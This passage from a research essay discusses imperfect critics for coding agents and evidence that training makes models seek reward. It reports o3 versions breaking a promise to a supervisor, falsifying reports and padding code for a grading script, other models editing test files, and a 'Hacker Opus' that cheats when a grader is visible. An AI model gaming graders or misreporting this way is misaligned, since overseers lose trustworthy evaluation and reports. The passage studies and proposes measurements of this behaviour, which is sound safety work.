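Training on an imperfect critic doesn't have to produce bad results. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a single critic, R4P, for both jobs. R4P reads an issue and four candidate patches, reasons about them, and lists the ones it judges correct, without running tests or reading the record of the agent's work. Comparing patches helps because each one may reveal relevant code that the others leave out.

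Xu and colleagues trained R4P on patches they had already labelled by running tests. Its reward was the share of patches it judged correctly in each group of four. This made lucky guesses less of a problem, because random guessing gets a single patch right half the time but all four right only one time in 16. R4P misjudged 27.8% of 1,340 patches from other agents.

Xu and colleagues then trained a coding agent, Mini-SE, entirely on R4P's verdicts. Within 300 steps it resolved 26.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, ten percentage points more than the model it started from. Its results on real tests rose steadily along with its reward from R4P. When R4P also chose among several of the trained agent's patches, the share of issues resolved rose to 32.8%.

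That last gain of 6.6 points, which came from R4P's choices, is evidence that training did not mainly teach Mini-SE to write patches that fool R4P. If it had, R4P should have become a poor judge of those patches. An imperfect critic can evidently help train a model and still usefully rank its results, at least for a while.

But Mini-SE had few ways to cheat. It could search and edit code but not run commands, and its editing tool discarded any change with a syntax error. That check might have blocked some of the invalid solutions that Sun, Song and colleagues' agent learned to submit. R4P also reasons before answering, unlike the critic that trained their agent. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

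Another option is to let the critic distribute credit within a run without deciding whether the run succeeded. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, do this for long tasks. Their critic estimates the value of intermediate states, and the system runs extra continuations from the states where more evidence should correct the critic the most. In the main experiments, the corrected value of a state is

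(critic's estimate + n × average value from the continuations) / (1 + n),

where n is the number of continuations that branch off from the state. If the critic gives a hopeless state 0.9 and three continuations all fail, the corrected value is 0.9/4, or about 0.23.

Each stretch of the run gets credit for any reward it earns plus the change in the critic's estimated value from its start to its end. A stretch that ends in an overrated state therefore gets too much credit, and the next stretch gets too little by the same amount. Over the whole run these errors cancel, and the total credit is the real outcome minus the estimated value of the starting point. The critic can still reinforce the wrong step, but it can't make a failed run look like a success. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this method reached 55.4% accuracy on a benchmark of difficult searches, compared with 48.2% for GRPO. The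 method depends on a trustworthy final outcome, which developers lack when they use R4P.

### A general tendency to satisfy graders

A proposer could also aim at a critic it has never encountered. Training on many graded tasks might teach it to work out what the grader rewards, and it could then do the same with any new evaluator. This would make it something like Turner's grader-optimizer. Such a model is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what people want, it behaves just like a model that aims to help.

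Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished serving users from seeking reward by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. A model that serves users should follow the users' preference in both cases, while a model that seeks reward should follow the grader's.

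The two parties had to be set against each other because models generalized from one party's preferences to another's. In earlier trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must favor it too, and adopted it. The documents also never described how an AI behaves, so the models had no example to copy.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

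logit(rate of a behavior when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it),

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). It is positive when the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between other pairs of parties changed much less. If later versions had only learned the documents better, all the gaps should have grown.

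They also tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
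|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version showed a similarly large gap on another task, which tempted it to falsify reports.

This amounts to a replacement test on the model's beliefs. Replacing the evaluator that the late version believed in changed its behavior a great deal, even though there was no separate evaluator to swap and no new reward had reinforced the change. This is better evidence than Gwern's bandit example that training can make a real language model do something like consult an evaluator internally.

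Training on exploits seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured how closely each model's choice between two ways of building a list followed the grader's supposed preference, before and after this training. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned more than how to edit them.

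The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The increase was clear on simple Python problems and the promise task but less consistent on two of the other main sets. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward seeker, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model can also mean that the documents didn't work properly.

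The tendency may also depend on the setting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on its worst training environments. The result, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It helped with harmful requests only when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A scaffold might accidentally provide both cues if it includes a notice that a judge will score every attempt and leaves the judge's instructions in the working folder.

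### Why varied training may favor this tendency

When training covers several environments, it reinforces a strategy that works in all of them more often than a trick that works in only one. Suppose a local trick starts at 1% of behavior in its environment, and grader-following starts at 0.01% in every environment. Each update on which a strategy works multiplies its weight relative to ordinary behavior by 1.05, and training lasts 200 updates. With a single environment, both strategies grow at the same rate, so the trick ends up at about 98% of behavior and grader-following at about 1%. With ten environments, each local trick is reinforced on only 20 updates and grader-following on all 200, so grader-following ends up at about 63% and the local trick stays at about 1%.

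*Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in a more careful toy model of this kind. Enough variety in training can make grader-following dominate even if it starts out very unlikely. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires variety to increase by a roughly constant factor.

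Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. The argument that varied environments favor reward-seeking needs such a test, because reading instructions carefully and checking one's work are useful across environments too. Variety therefore doesn't favor reward-seeking over these honest general skills unless reward-seeking also scores better or is easier to learn. It can score better where graders are flawed, because a model that tracks the grader also gains from the flaws.

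Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues tested a proposer whose candidates a critic ranks at run time. The o3 experiments changed the model's beliefs about the grader used in training. A proposer might treat the scaffold's critic as one more grader, or it might keep writing for the unit tests from its training. In the latter case, a critic with different weaknesses from those tests could often catch its exploits. There are hints of the first possibility, which is more worrying. In one hand-picked transcript, an o3 version found a grading script in its working environment and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it.

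### Measuring how the proposer responds to the critic

A developer could start with how often the proposer cheats on a single attempt. The security startup Gray Swan measured this across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rates, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the highest. The last column shows the formula's results for best-of-16.

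| Model | Rate of reward hacking | Chance that 16 attempts include a hack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that a model is equally likely to cheat in every scenario. If the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios, the average chance is lower than the column shows. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, and drawing 16 attempts wouldn't raise it. Either way, some current models' habits as proposers offer little protection in situations like these, so preventing cheating depends mainly on the critic.

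To find out whether the proposer is aiming at the critic or repeating a habit, which the developer can't tell from these rates, the developer needs to compare the proposer's exploits with and without knowledge of the critic, before the critic ranks them. One group of attempts could get no information about the critic, a second an accurate description of what it rewards and misses, and a third a false description that reverses its preferences. If the exploits change to suit whichever critic the prompt describes, the proposer is responding to the critic and not just repeating a habit.

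For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the comparison needs roughly 770 attempts in each group if the rates are 1% and 3%, and about 7,800 if they are 0.1% and 0.3%. The difference matters because going from 1% to 3% raises the chance that a set of 16 candidates contains an exploit from 15% to 39%. Testing with a prompt may also underestimate the problem, because a capable model can recognize the prompt as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. The researchers trained on documents partly to avoid this.

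The developer should also record the critic's score for each exploit found, because a middling score has different effects in ranking and in training. An exploit that scores higher than 60% of attempts is almost never selected in best-of-16 ranking. But if its score is above the group's average, reinforcement learning on the same critic would gradually make the exploit more common.
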